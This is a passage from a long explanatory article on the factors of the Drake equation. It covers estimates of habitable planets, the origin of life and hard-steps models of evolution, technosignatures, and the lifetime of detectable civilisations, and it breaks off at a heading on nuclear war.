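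A planet can meet any of these definitions without having water, or even air. Liu found only eight confirmed planets that transit, lie in the habitable zone and have a radius within about 25% of the Earth's. All eight orbit cool dwarf stars, and nobody has shown that any planet outside the Solar System is habitable. But the definitions also leave out moons such as Europa, which probably has an ocean under its ice. A habitable-zone rate can therefore overestimate or underestimate ne.

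### Red dwarfs and the Webb telescope

Red dwarfs stay active for longer than Sun-like stars, and their X-rays and ultraviolet light can strip a planet's atmosphere. Astronomers have begun to use the James Webb Space Telescope to test whether the rocky planets around these stars have any atmosphere left. In 2023 a team led by Thomas Greene measured the heat from TRAPPIST-1 b, the innermost of seven rocky planets around a very small red dwarf. Its day side was at about 230 °C, as hot as bare rock should be at that distance, whereas a thick atmosphere would have carried some of the heat to the night side. Sebastian Zieba's team then found that the next planet out, TRAPPIST-1 c, was too hot to have a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere like Venus's.

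Both planets are too close to the star to be in the habitable zone, and an atmosphere is hardest to keep at that distance. TRAPPIST-1 e is a better test because it is in the zone. Webb's first results for it, from 2025, ruled out a light, hydrogen-rich atmosphere but could not distinguish bare rock from a heavier atmosphere like ours, partly because spots on the star distort the signal.

The rate at which the Galaxy produces habitable-zone planets depends heavily on which stars are counted. If planets of every kind of star count, and the average is between 0.1 and 0.6 per star, the Galaxy produces 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 of them a year. This is close to the range of 0.2 to 2.5 obtained by multiplying the 1961 guesses. If only planets of G dwarfs count, the range is about 0.03 to 0.17 a year.

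### The Rare Earth equation

The palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee argued in *Rare Earth* (2000) that a planet needs much more than the right distance from its star. They thought that microbes might be common but that animals and other complex life were probably very rare. Their version of the equation is usually written as

N = N* × fp × fpm × ne × fg × fi × fc × fl × fm × fj × fme

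Here N is the number of planets in the Galaxy with complex life, so the equation stops short of intelligence and technology. N* is the number of stars, and fp and ne are much as in Drake's version. Several of the other symbols have new meanings:

- fpm is the fraction of planets that are rocky.
- fg is the fraction of stars in a favourable part of the Galaxy, with enough heavy elements to make planets and not too much radiation.
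- fi is the fraction of habitable planets on which microbes arise. Drake used fl for this.
- fc is the fraction of those on which complex life evolves.
- fl is the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which complex life is present.
- fm is the fraction of planets with a large moon, which steadies the tilt of the axis and so the climate.
- fj is the fraction of planetary systems with a giant planet like Jupiter, which may deflect comets.
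- fme is the fraction of planets that have few enough mass extinctions.

Ward and Brownlee did not calculate N, but they pointed out that if any one factor is close to zero, so is the product. Many moderately small factors have the same effect. For example, seven factors of one-tenth each make N ten million times smaller.

Other researchers have questioned whether all these conditions are necessary. Jack Lissauer and colleagues simulated an Earth without the Moon in 2012 and found that its tilt typically stayed within a range 20 to 25 degrees wide for hundreds of millions of years. Earlier work had suggested swings of up to 85 degrees. Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones found that Jupiter deflects some objects away from the Earth but sends others towards it, and that a smaller giant in its place could cause more impacts than no giant.

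Even the necessary conditions may not be independent. Zang and colleagues estimate from a microlensing survey that the frequency of giant planets is about 12%, which is a reasonable first guess for fj. But Bryson and colleagues note that systems with small inner planets may be more likely than others to have an outer giant. If so, multiplying η⊕ by 12% would remove too many planets.

### Oceans, continents and plate tectonics

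The geologists Robert Stern and Taras Gerya proposed a shorter list of factors in 2024. They replace Drake's fi, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves, with two factors. The first is the fraction of planets with life that have both large oceans and continents, since Stern and Gerya think life needs water to begin and dry land to develop technology. The second is the fraction of those planets on which plate tectonics has lasted for at least 500 million years. They think plate tectonics speeds up evolution because moving plates separate and rejoin habitats, and build mountains whose erosion supplies nutrients to the oceans.

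They put the first factor between 0.0002 and 0.01 and the second below 0.17, so the product is at most about 0.00003 to 0.002. The participants at Green Bank in 1961 used 1 instead. This change alone reduces their range of 20 to 50,000,000 civilisations to roughly 0.0006 to 100,000.

The argument for plate tectonics depends heavily on timing. Stern and Gerya believe modern plate tectonics began less than a billion years ago, shortly before animals appeared. Many geologists think it started around three billion years ago or earlier, in which case it ran for about two billion years without producing animals. It is also not clear that a planet needs moving plates to keep a stable climate. Bradford Foley and Andrew Smye calculated in 2018 that volcanoes on a planet with a single unbroken shell could release enough carbon dioxide to keep it temperate for one to five billion years, if it had suitable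 amounts of carbon and internal heat.

A deeper problem is that Earth is our only example of a planet with intelligent life, so we can't tell whether that life needed oceans, continents, moving plates or a large moon. Stern and Gerya may have identified a real bottleneck, but their numbers are guesses about planets whose surfaces nobody has seen.

### Counting each requirement once

Adding a factor to the Drake equation is legitimate as long as the others change to match. Suppose there are 0.1 habitable-zone planets per star, half of them have liquid water, and life arises on a fifth of the wet ones but never on the dry ones. If only wet planets count as suitable, ne = 0.05 and fl = 0.2; if every habitable-zone planet counts, ne = 0.1 and fl = 0.1. Either way, the product is 0.01 planets with life per star. But combining the first ne with the second fl gives 0.005, because this counts the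 need for water twice.

The rates measured from Kepler data cover only a planet's size and the starlight it receives. Anyone who uses them for ne therefore has to account for everything else life may need, such as an atmosphere, moons or plate tectonics, in fl.

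## The origin of life and of intelligence

Earth is the only planet on which we know that life arose (fl) and that intelligence followed (fi). Intelligent observers can evolve only on planets where both steps occurred, so we would find ourselves on such a planet whether they were one in two or one in a trillion. Because of this selection effect, we can infer little about either factor from the fact that life and intelligence arose here, and most attempts to estimate the factors rely instead on when they arose.

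### A rate for the origin of life

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* treats abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living chemistry, as an event that happens at random at some average rate. Let λ be the number of such events per year in each unit volume of suitable material, V the volume of that material on the planet, and t the time for which it stays suitable. The expected number of origins is then λVt, and the chance of at least one is

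fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

by the same reasoning that makes e^(−N) the chance of an empty Galaxy.

Suppose a planet has 1,000 cubic kilometres of warm, mineral-rich pools for 500 million years. If life starts in each cubic kilometre once every 100 billion years on average, λVt is 5 and fl is 0.993. If the rate is a million times lower, λVt and fl are both 0.000005, so one such planet in 200,000 has life. Doubling the volume of the pools would double fl in the second case but barely change it in the first, where nearly every planet already has life.

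For fl to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, λVt must lie between about 0.1 and 2.3. That range spans little more than one order of magnitude, while Sandberg, Drexler and Ord assign λVt an uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude. So fl is probably either close to 1 or very small.

The time could be as short as 10 million years if the chemistry needs a rare geological episode, or as long as 10 billion years if it can happen whenever a planet is habitable. The volume could shrink by a factor of ten billion or more if the first long molecules formed only in thin films near a source of heat. The rate is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows which reactions led to life. The formula also treats what was surely a long series of chemical steps as a single event. Spiegel and Turner use a similar model in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011)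 and accept this simplification, arguing that scientists know too little to justify anything more detailed.

### Life's early start

Crystals of zircon, a durable mineral, show that the Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed fossils are microbes in Australian rocks 3.465 billion years old. Some 3.7-billion-year-old structures in Greenland look like stromatolites, the layered mounds that microbial mats build, but some geologists think they are only deformed rock. Some zircons from 4.1 billion years ago contain carbon with unusually little of the heavier isotope carbon-13. Living things leave carbon like this, but other processes may too. In 2024, Edmund Moody and colleagues used differences between genes to estimate that the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) of all present life lived 4.2 billion years ago.

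Life appeared within 200 to 940 million years of the first oceans. We could not have observed a late start, which weakens the common conclusion that life must start easily. Suppose evolution always needs 3.7 billion years to get from microbes to people, and the brightening Sun will make the Earth unfit for complex life in another 0.9 billion. Then life had to begin by 2.8 billion years ago for people to evolve here, however slow abiogenesis usually is.

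Spiegel and Turner calculated how strong the evidence from life's early start remains, given this objection. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, giving a new probability (the posterior). If abiogenesis is very fast, an early start is practically certain. If it is very slow but happened here anyway, it was equally likely at any moment that left enough time for us to evolve, and the chance of an early start is the fraction of that period that counts as early.

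In the optimistic case, life appeared within 200 million years out of a possible 3 billion, so the early start favours a fast rate of life's emergence over a slow one by 15 to 1. In the most cautious cases, life appeared within 800 million years out of a possible 900 million, and the ratio is only 1.1 to 1. Statisticians usually require a ratio of at least 10 to call evidence strong. A start within 10 million years would give a ratio of 300, but there is no direct evidence that life began so quickly.

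Even the optimistic dates provide a ratio of at most 15, so the prior has a large influence on the result. Spiegel and Turner preferred a prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, and in one example they let the rate range from one origin per trillion years to one per million years. With that range, the optimistic dates lower the probability of a rate below one per billion years from 50% to 12%. Allowing still lower rates would raise that 12%, and nobody knows how low the range should extend.

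In 2002, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95% confidence that life arises on at least 13% of Earth-like planets. Their method implicitly treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which all but excludes very small values before any evidence is considered. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, also thought this conclusion too strong, and found that life's early start on Earth does not even rule out that life arose only once in the history of the universe.

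### Odds of thirteen to one

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long evolution takes to produce intelligence. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, estimated that time together with the rate of abiogenesis. He treated the origin of life and the rise of intelligent observers as two random events, where the second could happen only after the first. Both had to fit into the 5.3 billion years between the first oceans and the expected end of plant life.

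He then compared a world where life typically starts much faster than the evidence requires with one where it typically takes much longer. If intelligence is slow to evolve, the odds in favour of a fast start are roughly T/(2t), where T is the 5.3 billion years and t is the delay before the first evidence of life. This is a minimum, because the odds are higher if intelligence evolves faster.

The formula makes intuitive sense. If life and intelligence both tend to arise very slowly but happen to arise within the period, their dates are like two random points in it. The chance that the earlier point falls within the first 204 million years is about one in 13. If life tends to arise quickly, such an early start is nearly certain, so the odds favour a quick origin of life by about 13 to 1.

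| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Delay after the first oceans (million years) | Minimum odds for fast abiogenesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian microfossils | 3.465 | 939 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Greenland stromatolites | 3.7 | 700 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircons | 4.1 | 304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Date of LUCA | 4.2 | 204 | 13 to 1 |

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) gives the last figure, which was the first to pass the usual threshold of 10. The uncertainty in LUCA's date gives a range of about 10 to 18. Kipping tried to lower the odds by changing his other assumptions. The odds stayed above 11 whatever lifespan he gave the biosphere, and at about 10 even if an unknown civilisation had lived during the Cambrian explosion, 535 million years ago. If life began on Mars and travelled here, they were 9 or 10.5, depending on how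 long the Earth stays habitable.

Kipping cautions that LUCA's date is a recent result that may not hold up, and that conditions like those of the early Earth could be very rare, in which case fast abiogenesis here would not mean that life is common. The final odds are also 13 to 1 only for someone who began with even odds. A chemist who had thought slow abiogenesis a thousand times more likely should still think it 77 times more likely.

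In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) compared earlier authors' formulas and found them compatible. The formulas differ mainly in which facts are treated as already known. In their simplified version of Kipping's model, life appears half a billion years into a habitable period of 10 billion. The best-fitting rate is then about two origins per billion years, but the observed date is only about seven times as probable at that rate as at a very low one. They conclude that the early start does not rule out the pessimistic possibilities. The dates support a high fl, but not strongly enough to overturn a serious chemical argument for a low one.

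### The search for a second origin

Life that arose independently of ours would be much better evidence than any date for the start of life on Earth. Our existence requires life on Earth but not on a second planet nearby, so the selection effect disappears. Spiegel and Turner used Mars as their example. If Mars was suitable for life for 500 million years and abiogenesis has the same rate on both planets, a rate of one origin per trillion years gives a one in 2,000 chance of life on Mars, and lower rates give smaller chances. Finding such life would therefore count more heavily against a rate the lower it is, without limit, whereas the early start of life on Earth counts against low rates by a factor of 15 at best.

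A discovery on a distant planet would need more careful interpretation, because astronomers may examine many planets before they find one with life. Finding life on one planet in a thousand would suggest an fl of about 0.001. Even that result would rule out nearly all the very low values that are still possible.

Brewer and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that Earth was still the only planet confirmed to have life. One of the two candidates that have attracted the most attention is a Martian mudstone with small, dark-rimmed spots, which NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in 2024. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that the rock contains organic carbon and that the spots are rich in what appear to be the iron minerals vivianite and greigite. Microbes often produce these minerals on Earth, but they can also form without life, and the rover's instruments cannot distinguish between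 the two origins. The sample is still on Mars. In January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund NASA's existing plan to bring it back, while China hopes to launch its own Mars sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, in about 2028.

The other candidate is K2-18 b, a planet 124 light-years away and about 2.6 times as wide as the Earth. In April 2025 Nikku Madhusudhan's team used the Webb telescope and reported possible signs of dimethyl sulphide in the planet's atmosphere. On Earth this gas comes mostly from marine plankton. Other teams reanalysed the data and found no convincing sign of the gas. Astronomers have also detected it in a comet, so it can form without life.

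Even confirmed life on Mars might not be a second origin, because meteorites have carried rock between Mars and the Earth. Life around another star would almost certainly have originated independently of ours. Kipping estimates that an object from outside the Solar System hits the Earth about once in 200 million years. For life to have arrived that way by the time of the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), practically every such object would have had to carry it.

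Life could also have begun a second time on Earth without leaving any trace. The palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine calculated in 1983 that life could have started at least ten times with only one line surviving. The first organisms may have eaten or outcompeted any later ones. The common ancestry of all living things is therefore poor evidence that abiogenesis is difficult.

### One species in fifty billion

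The biologist Ernst Mayr thought the Earth's record was enough to show that intelligence like ours is improbable. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) summarises the argument he made in a debate with Carl Sagan: about 50 billion species have lived on Earth, and only one has evolved this kind of intelligence. Eyes, by contrast, have evolved perhaps 40 times, and Mayr regarded them as "not at all improbable".

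The figure of 50 billion species is weaker evidence for a low fi than it looks, because fi is a fraction of planets and a planet can have billions of species. If each of 50 billion species had an independent chance of one in 50 billion, 63% of such planets would produce intelligence. Sagan similarly replied that many unlikely routes can add up to a likely outcome. He also argued that if the Earth is a fair sample, we should expect other planets to turn out like it, and if it is not, Mayr should not have generalised from it. But here he overlooked the selection effect, since the Earth may be quite typical of planets with intelligent life but very unusual among planets with microbes.

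Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, provides a better objection to Mayr. Crows and octopuses both use tools, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably a tiny marine worm. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reviews this evidence and finds that nearly every ability behind human technology exists to some degree in other animals. It also suggests that our success may have kept other species from achieving the same, since humans may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction.

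Many ingredients of intelligence evolve readily, but only our lineage has combined them into a technological species. Lineweaver has pointed out that several continents were isolated for tens of millions of years, and nothing like human intelligence evolved on any of them except Africa. Neanderthals add little evidence that intelligence evolves repeatedly, because they inherited their large brains from ancestors they shared with us. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) cites them and the Denisovans, another extinct human group, as further intelligent species. It assumes that evolution always leads to an industrial species after about 4 billion years, which amounts to setting fi and fc to 1. A few closely related species are weak evidence for that assumption.

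### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than the stable life of a star like the Sun. It appeared on Earth when the planet was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun's stable life is about 10 billion years. Carter saw no connection between biological evolution and the burning of a star, so it would be a strange coincidence if the two typically took about the same time. If evolution were typically much faster, we should have appeared on a young Earth. If it were typically much slower, most planets would run out of time, and the few that produced observers would have to do so before their star changed. Those observers would find, as we do, that intelligence had taken a large part of their star's stable life to appear.

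Carter explained the long time intelligence took to evolve on Earth by a few "hard steps", each of which is necessary for intelligence and typically takes longer than the planet stays habitable. He first proposed one or two such steps, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and the last breakthrough in the development of the brain as candidates.

If there are n hard steps in sequence, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is proportional to t^n. Suppose a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and needs two steps, one that takes 100 billion years on average and another that takes 10,000 billion. Only about one such planet in 80,000 completes both. On those planets, each step takes about 1.7 billion years on average, which leaves another 1.7 billion. The second step takes no longer than the first, despite being a hundred times harder, because planets where it was slow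 did not complete it in time.

On average, n hard steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 equal parts, so the time left after the last step gives an estimate of n. Carter believed that the Earth had about 5 billion years left, which suggests one step. In most later models, complex life has only about another billion years, so estimates of n have risen. Andrew Watson found that four steps fit best, and Carter raised his own estimate to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). David Waltham found that up to 12 steps were compatible with the timing.

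The timing of a single late arrival is weak evidence, though. Kipping applied his 2020 method to the evolution of intelligence and found odds of only about 3 to 2 that it would rarely happen again if the Earth's history were rerun. He could exclude a typical time for intelligence to evolve that was much shorter than a billion years, but a few billion years fits the dates quite well. Carter dismissed that possibility only because he thought it implausible in advance.

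Hard steps after the origin of life also weaken the case for easy abiogenesis. Kipping calculated odds of 13 to 1 in its favour by assuming that only one slow step followed. If four did, an early origin is less surprising, because the first of five random points tends to fall earlier than the first of two. With four, the same calculation gives odds between 5 to 1 and 6 to 1, well short of the usual threshold for strong evidence.

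### Putting numbers on the steps

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of several transitions instead of the last one alone. They assumed that the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years, and considered up to four transitions: the origin of life (3.8 billion years ago), cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion) and human intelligence (now). Each transition has an unknown average waiting time, and their prior for it gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from about five minutes, roughly the shortest time in which bacteria divide, to 10 billion billion years.

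The table shows the probability, under this model, that an Earth-like planet's chance of completing all the steps exceeds a given value. The figures in brackets are the probabilities before taking the dates into account.

| Steps included | Chance above 1% | Chance above one in a trillion | Chance above one in a trillion trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life, intelligence | 2.6% (42%) | 25% (66%) | 68% (94%) |
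| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 0.2% (27%) | 6% (51%) | 30% (84%) |
| All four | 0.03% (18%) | 1.4% (39%) | 11% (71%) |

The dates of these transitions can rule out short average waiting times but not long ones. A step that took a billion years is very unlikely to have an average waiting time of a hundred million. But if observers exist only where every step succeeded, an average waiting time of a trillion years fits the fossil record about as well as one a million times longer. The probability assigned to extreme rarity therefore depends on the upper end of the prior on waiting times.

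Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how far they would have to lower that upper end to change the result. In one three-step case, they would have to rule out waiting times longer than 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that the chance of success is above one in ten, and they consider that limit unreasonably strict. If a transition requires one exact combination of 100 features, each either present or absent, it would take about 10^30 times longer by chance alone than if any combination worked.

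This is a good reason to take very long waiting times seriously, but it isn't evidence that any real transition worked that way. Natural selection can often reach a complicated result through useful intermediate stages. The percentages in the table are small in large part because we don't know how these transitions happened.

A second, independent example of an evolutionary step would help in judging its difficulty as much as it would for the origin of life. Multicellular organisms have evolved more than 40 times, so multicellularity in general cannot be an extremely hard step. Evidence that a step happened earlier would help much less. Even if complex cells existed 3 billion years ago, the average waiting time for them could still be more than a trillion years.

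### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues question whether the steps were rare and how their timing has been explained. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is about 840 million years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues accept that Carter's model predicts this fairly even spacing.

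A step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times. The ancestors of plants acquired chloroplasts, the parts of the cell that carry out photosynthesis, by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event unique, until they found that *Paulinella*, a genus of amoebae, had done much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If such a small group had lived a billion years earlier and died out, we would probably never have known about it. In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have kept others from doing so. The first organisms to produce oxygen, for example, could have outcompeted any that were beginning to evolve the same ability.

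Humans may have arrived late in the Earth's history because an industrial species could not have lived here much earlier. The atmosphere contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history had passed. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and an open fire needs about 88%.

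Oxygen explains the late arrival of humans better than it explains the earlier steps. Complex cells need very little oxygen, and the atmosphere has had enough for them for at least 2.2 billion years. By some estimates, it also had enough for animals hundreds of millions of years before the first known animals. Mills and colleagues mention other possible constraints, such as nutrients and temperature, but the evidence for these is less clear.

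Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen argument. They assumed that the last two transitions were impossible until oxygen had risen, which they dated to about 800 million years ago, and that the final one was also impossible until vertebrates lived on land. These assumptions made fast transitions more probable, but more than 60% of the probability remained on rates that give a planet less than one chance in a trillion of producing intelligence. This result again depends on the wide prior, but it shows that a delay caused by oxygen does not by itself mean that the later steps are easy.

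The slow rise of oxygen also needs an explanation. If it was bound to happen once photosynthesis had evolved, as some models suggest, a planet needs only enough time. If it was unlikely to happen in time, there is still a hard step, but it is geological rather than biological, as Mills and colleagues acknowledge. They also do not know whether oxygen rose quickly or slowly on Earth compared with other planets. They do not claim to have disproved Carter's model, and Mills told Nautilus that they were "raising the possibility that hard steps do not exist at all".

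The economist Robin Hanson, who has long defended the model, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that roughly three to nine hard steps still account for most of the facts. He added that fewer would be enough if some of the time was spent waiting for suitable conditions, so both explanations can be partly right. They imply very different values of fi, because even one step with an average waiting time of a trillion years would mean that intelligence arose on fewer than one in a hundred planets with life.

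Astronomers could help decide between these possibilities by studying the atmospheres of other planets. If abiogenesis is a hard step, signs of life should be rare even on planets much like the Earth. If life starts easily but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers should find many atmospheres like the early Earth's and hardly any rich in oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

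## Detectable technology and its lifetime

A planet with intelligent life adds to N only if its inhabitants produce signs that astronomers elsewhere could detect, and only while those signs last. The factor fc covers the first condition and L the second, and both depend on which signs count. The participants at Green Bank had radio transmissions in mind. Astronomers now look for any sign of technology detectable from a distance, called a technosignature.

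### What counts as detectable

Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, estimate how far away our own technology would be noticeable to astronomers with equipment like ours or somewhat better. The distance depends on the kind of sign:

- Deliberate signals carry furthest. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message into space, and a similar telescope could pick it up about 3,000 light-years away. But the broadcast lasted less than three minutes, so someone would have to be listening at the right moment.
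- Leaked radio is much weaker. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio observatory now under construction, may in its full form be able to detect the combined signals of aircraft and other radar from about ten light-years away.
- Industrial gases build up in a planet's air. A large space telescope of a kind that NASA has studied might detect nitrogen oxides on an Earth-like planet 33 light-years away. These gases also have natural sources, so *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* proposes looking for two industrial gases that life on Earth does not make.
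- Large structures could be visible from much further away. Solar collectors covering part of a planet would change the light it reflects, and a swarm of them around a star would give off waste heat, although many natural objects give off similar heat.

The choice of what counts as detectable technology affects both fc and L. A society that burned coal for 10,000 years and never built a radio transmitter would be detectable by its gases but not by its radio. The Earth's detectable phase has lasted about a century if only radio counts, and perhaps several thousand years if the effects of farming also count. The product of fc and L is meaningless if the two factors use different definitions.

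Estimates of fc usually come from human history, as Morrison's did in 1961. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, guesses that about one human civilisation in a thousand has become technological. He also considers a value of one in ten million, because only one of some 8.2 million living species has done so, and settles on one in 10,000. But fc is a fraction of planets, and a planet needs only one success, so these estimates have the same weakness as Mayr's count of species. The Earth's record is one success in one attempt, and we could hardly have observed a failure, so the record is compatible with almost any value of fc.

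### How long the signs last

Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, stress that how long a technosignature lasts is almost entirely separate from how long its makers do. Tarter made the same point about L, which can be much shorter than a society's life or, if the society leaves relics, much longer. Solar collectors on an airless moon might last for hundreds of millions of years, according to Wright and colleagues, and the Voyager probes may drift between the stars for longer. However, Balbi and Ćirković deliberately ignore signal strength. A dead probe the size of a car may survive for a billion years, but no known instrument could detect it from another star.

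A civilisation may also begin again. Wright and colleagues point out that a collapse ends our technosignatures for good only if people die out or never recover, and that another species might develop technology after us. Suppose that a society is detectable for 1,000 years, collapses, takes 9,000 years to recover, and repeats this cycle for a million years. It is detectable for 100,000 years in all, so L is 100,000. Counting each recovery as a new civilisation would reduce L to 1,000 but make the birth rate 100 times higher, so either method gives the same N if used consistently.

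The geological record is too poor for us to be certain how long the Earth has hosted technology. Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank argued in 2019 that after some millions of years, geologists would still see our effect on the rocks but could not tell that technology had caused it. An earlier industrial species could therefore have gone unnoticed, though nobody has found any reason to think one existed.

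### When L decides the answer

If life, intelligence and technology follow on every suitable planet, civilisations arise at the same rate as such planets form, which is 0.4 to 2.4 a year if planets of all kinds of star count. The number of civilisations, N, is then between 0.4 and 2.4 times L, the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Astronomers have narrowed the planet formation rate to a factor of six, but L could be anything from 100 years to 10 billion, a factor of 100 million. An L of 100 years would give 40 to 240 civilisations, and an L of a million years would give 400,000 to 2.4 million.

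L loses this importance when the other factors are small. If only one suitable planet in a trillion produces a civilisation, N is at most 0.024 even if every civilisation lasts 10 billion years.

### Thirty-six civilisations

The most widely reported recent value of N comes from Westby and Conselice (2020), in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*. They assume that a suitable planet produces a civilisation after about 5 billion years, because the Earth did. They calculate N by multiplying the number of suitable planets of the right age by L, then dividing by the length of the period in which a civilisation could appear.

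In their strictest case, a civilisation can exist only while its star is between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old, and only if the star has at least as large a share of heavy elements as the Sun. They start with 250 billion stars. Of these, 1.5% are the right age, 49.8% have enough heavy elements, and there are 0.19 habitable-zone planets per star:

250 billion × 0.015 × 0.498 × 0.19 ≈ 355 million planets

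Each of these planets has one civilisation, which lasts for 100 years at some point in a window of a billion years. The chance that it exists now is one in ten million, so N is about 36, with an error range of 4 to 211. In the most generous case, a civilisation can appear at any time after 5 billion years and needs only a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements. N is then 928, with a range of 110 to about 2,900.

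Westby and Conselice call these figures lower limits because they take the roughly 100 years that our own civilisation has used radio as the shortest possible L. But L is an average, and it could be shorter than a century even though one civilisation has lasted that long. They also call their results upper limits because they assume that every suitable planet "will inevitably develop" a civilisation. The figure of 36 is the value N would have if all the assumptions held, rather than a limit of either kind.

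That assumption sets fl, fi and fc to 1. Westby and Conselice defend it by saying there is no evidence that the Earth is special, but this overlooks the selection effect. If one suitable planet in a thousand produced a civilisation, their estimate of 36 civilisations would fall to 0.036. The published error range does not account for this possibility because it includes only astronomical uncertainties, which matter much less. Replacing 0.19 planets per star with a value based on the lowest recent estimates would reduce the estimate only to about 17.

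A column from the Vatican Observatory (2020) called the work perfectly reasonable and said such a model is useful because it makes people state their assumptions, but reported that other scientists scorned the precision of "36 civilizations". Even if every suitable planet produces a civilisation, 36 of them would be so thinly spread that the nearest could be 17,000 light-years away. In the same strict case, civilisations would have to last about 3,060 years on average for a signal to reach the nearest neighbour within the sender's lifetime, and twice as long for a reply. If civilisations last only a century, contact isn't likely even if life and intelligence are certain to arise.

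### Human history and Gott's argument

The 100 years that Westby and Conselice used is the age of our radio technology, so it doesn't indicate when that technology will end. In 2002 the writer Michael Shermer averaged the lifespans of 60 past societies and got about 420 years, but the fall of a state rarely ends the use of its technology. After the Roman Empire fell, people elsewhere went on smelting iron and building ships. If one country collapsed today, the rest of the Earth would remain as detectable as before.

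In a 1993 paper in *Nature*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate something's lifetime from its age alone. If we observe it at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of its lifetime. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of the lifetime has passed and 39/40 remains. At the end, 39/40 has passed and 1/40 remains. There is therefore a 95% chance that the time remaining is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times the present age. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The same reasoning gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

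For a century of radio, Gott's rule gives a 95% range of 2.6 to 3,900 more years. This range has several problems as a limit on L. One is that the Drake equation needs the mean lifetime, and Gott's rule has no finite mean. The chance that the total lifetime exceeds x years is 100/x, so the median is 200 years, but rare, enormous values make the mean grow without limit. If no lifetime can exceed 10 billion years, the mean is about 1,900 years, nearly ten times the median.

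The range also depends on which activity we measure. If we choose farming, which began 10,000 years ago, the upper end is 390,000 years. The moment when we ask may not be random either, because people are likely to start asking about L soon after they invent radio, as Drake did, and anyone who asks near the beginning will get an answer that is too low. Westby and Conselice quote the science writer Philip Ball's objection that Gott "had spun phantom knowledge from complete ignorance". That is too harsh on the arithmetic, which is correct if the moment is random. Even then, it estimates the lifetime of one civilisation, while L is an average over all of them.

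### A few very long lifetimes

The average lifetime of civilisations can be very different from the typical one. If 999 civilisations last 1,000 years each and one lasts a billion, the mean is about a million years, and 99.9% of the civilisations existing at any given time would be long-lived. Wright and colleagues argue that L may well depend on a few very long lifetimes like this, and that human history is a poor guide to it.

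Balbi and Ćirković calculated how many technosignatures must have appeared within 1,000 light-years of the Earth over the Galaxy's history for us to expect one to be detectable today. If they appeared at a steady rate, the number is ten million for signs that last 1,000 years, 10,000 for signs that last a million, and ten for signs that last a billion. That volume contains about ten million star systems, so nearly every one would need to have produced a civilisation for us to expect a detectable sign of the 1,000-year kind.

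They then modelled a population of technosignatures whose risk of ending rises for the first 1,000 years, stays level until 10,000 years, and falls after that. The median lifetime was only about 800 years, but more than 1% lasted over a million years. About 30,000 technosignatures would have to appear for us to expect one to be detectable today, which is roughly the number needed if each lasted 200,000 years.

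The falling risk in the last stage, which Balbi and Ćirković chose as an illustration, produces this result. They point out that some technologies become more likely to survive the longer they have been in use, a pattern known as Lindy's law. It is unknown whether this applies to whole civilisations.

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) examines a different consequence of the same law. Signs that need upkeep use more energy the longer they last, so long-lived ones are probably less common than short-lived ones. In another simulation, Balbi and Ćirković had made every order of magnitude of lifetime equally common, and nearly everything detectable was very old. But if signs that last ten times as long are ten times as rare, their rarity cancels the advantage of being visible for longer, and the first sign we find need not be especially long-lived. This objection is weaker for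 relics, which need no upkeep.

### The risk of nuclear war

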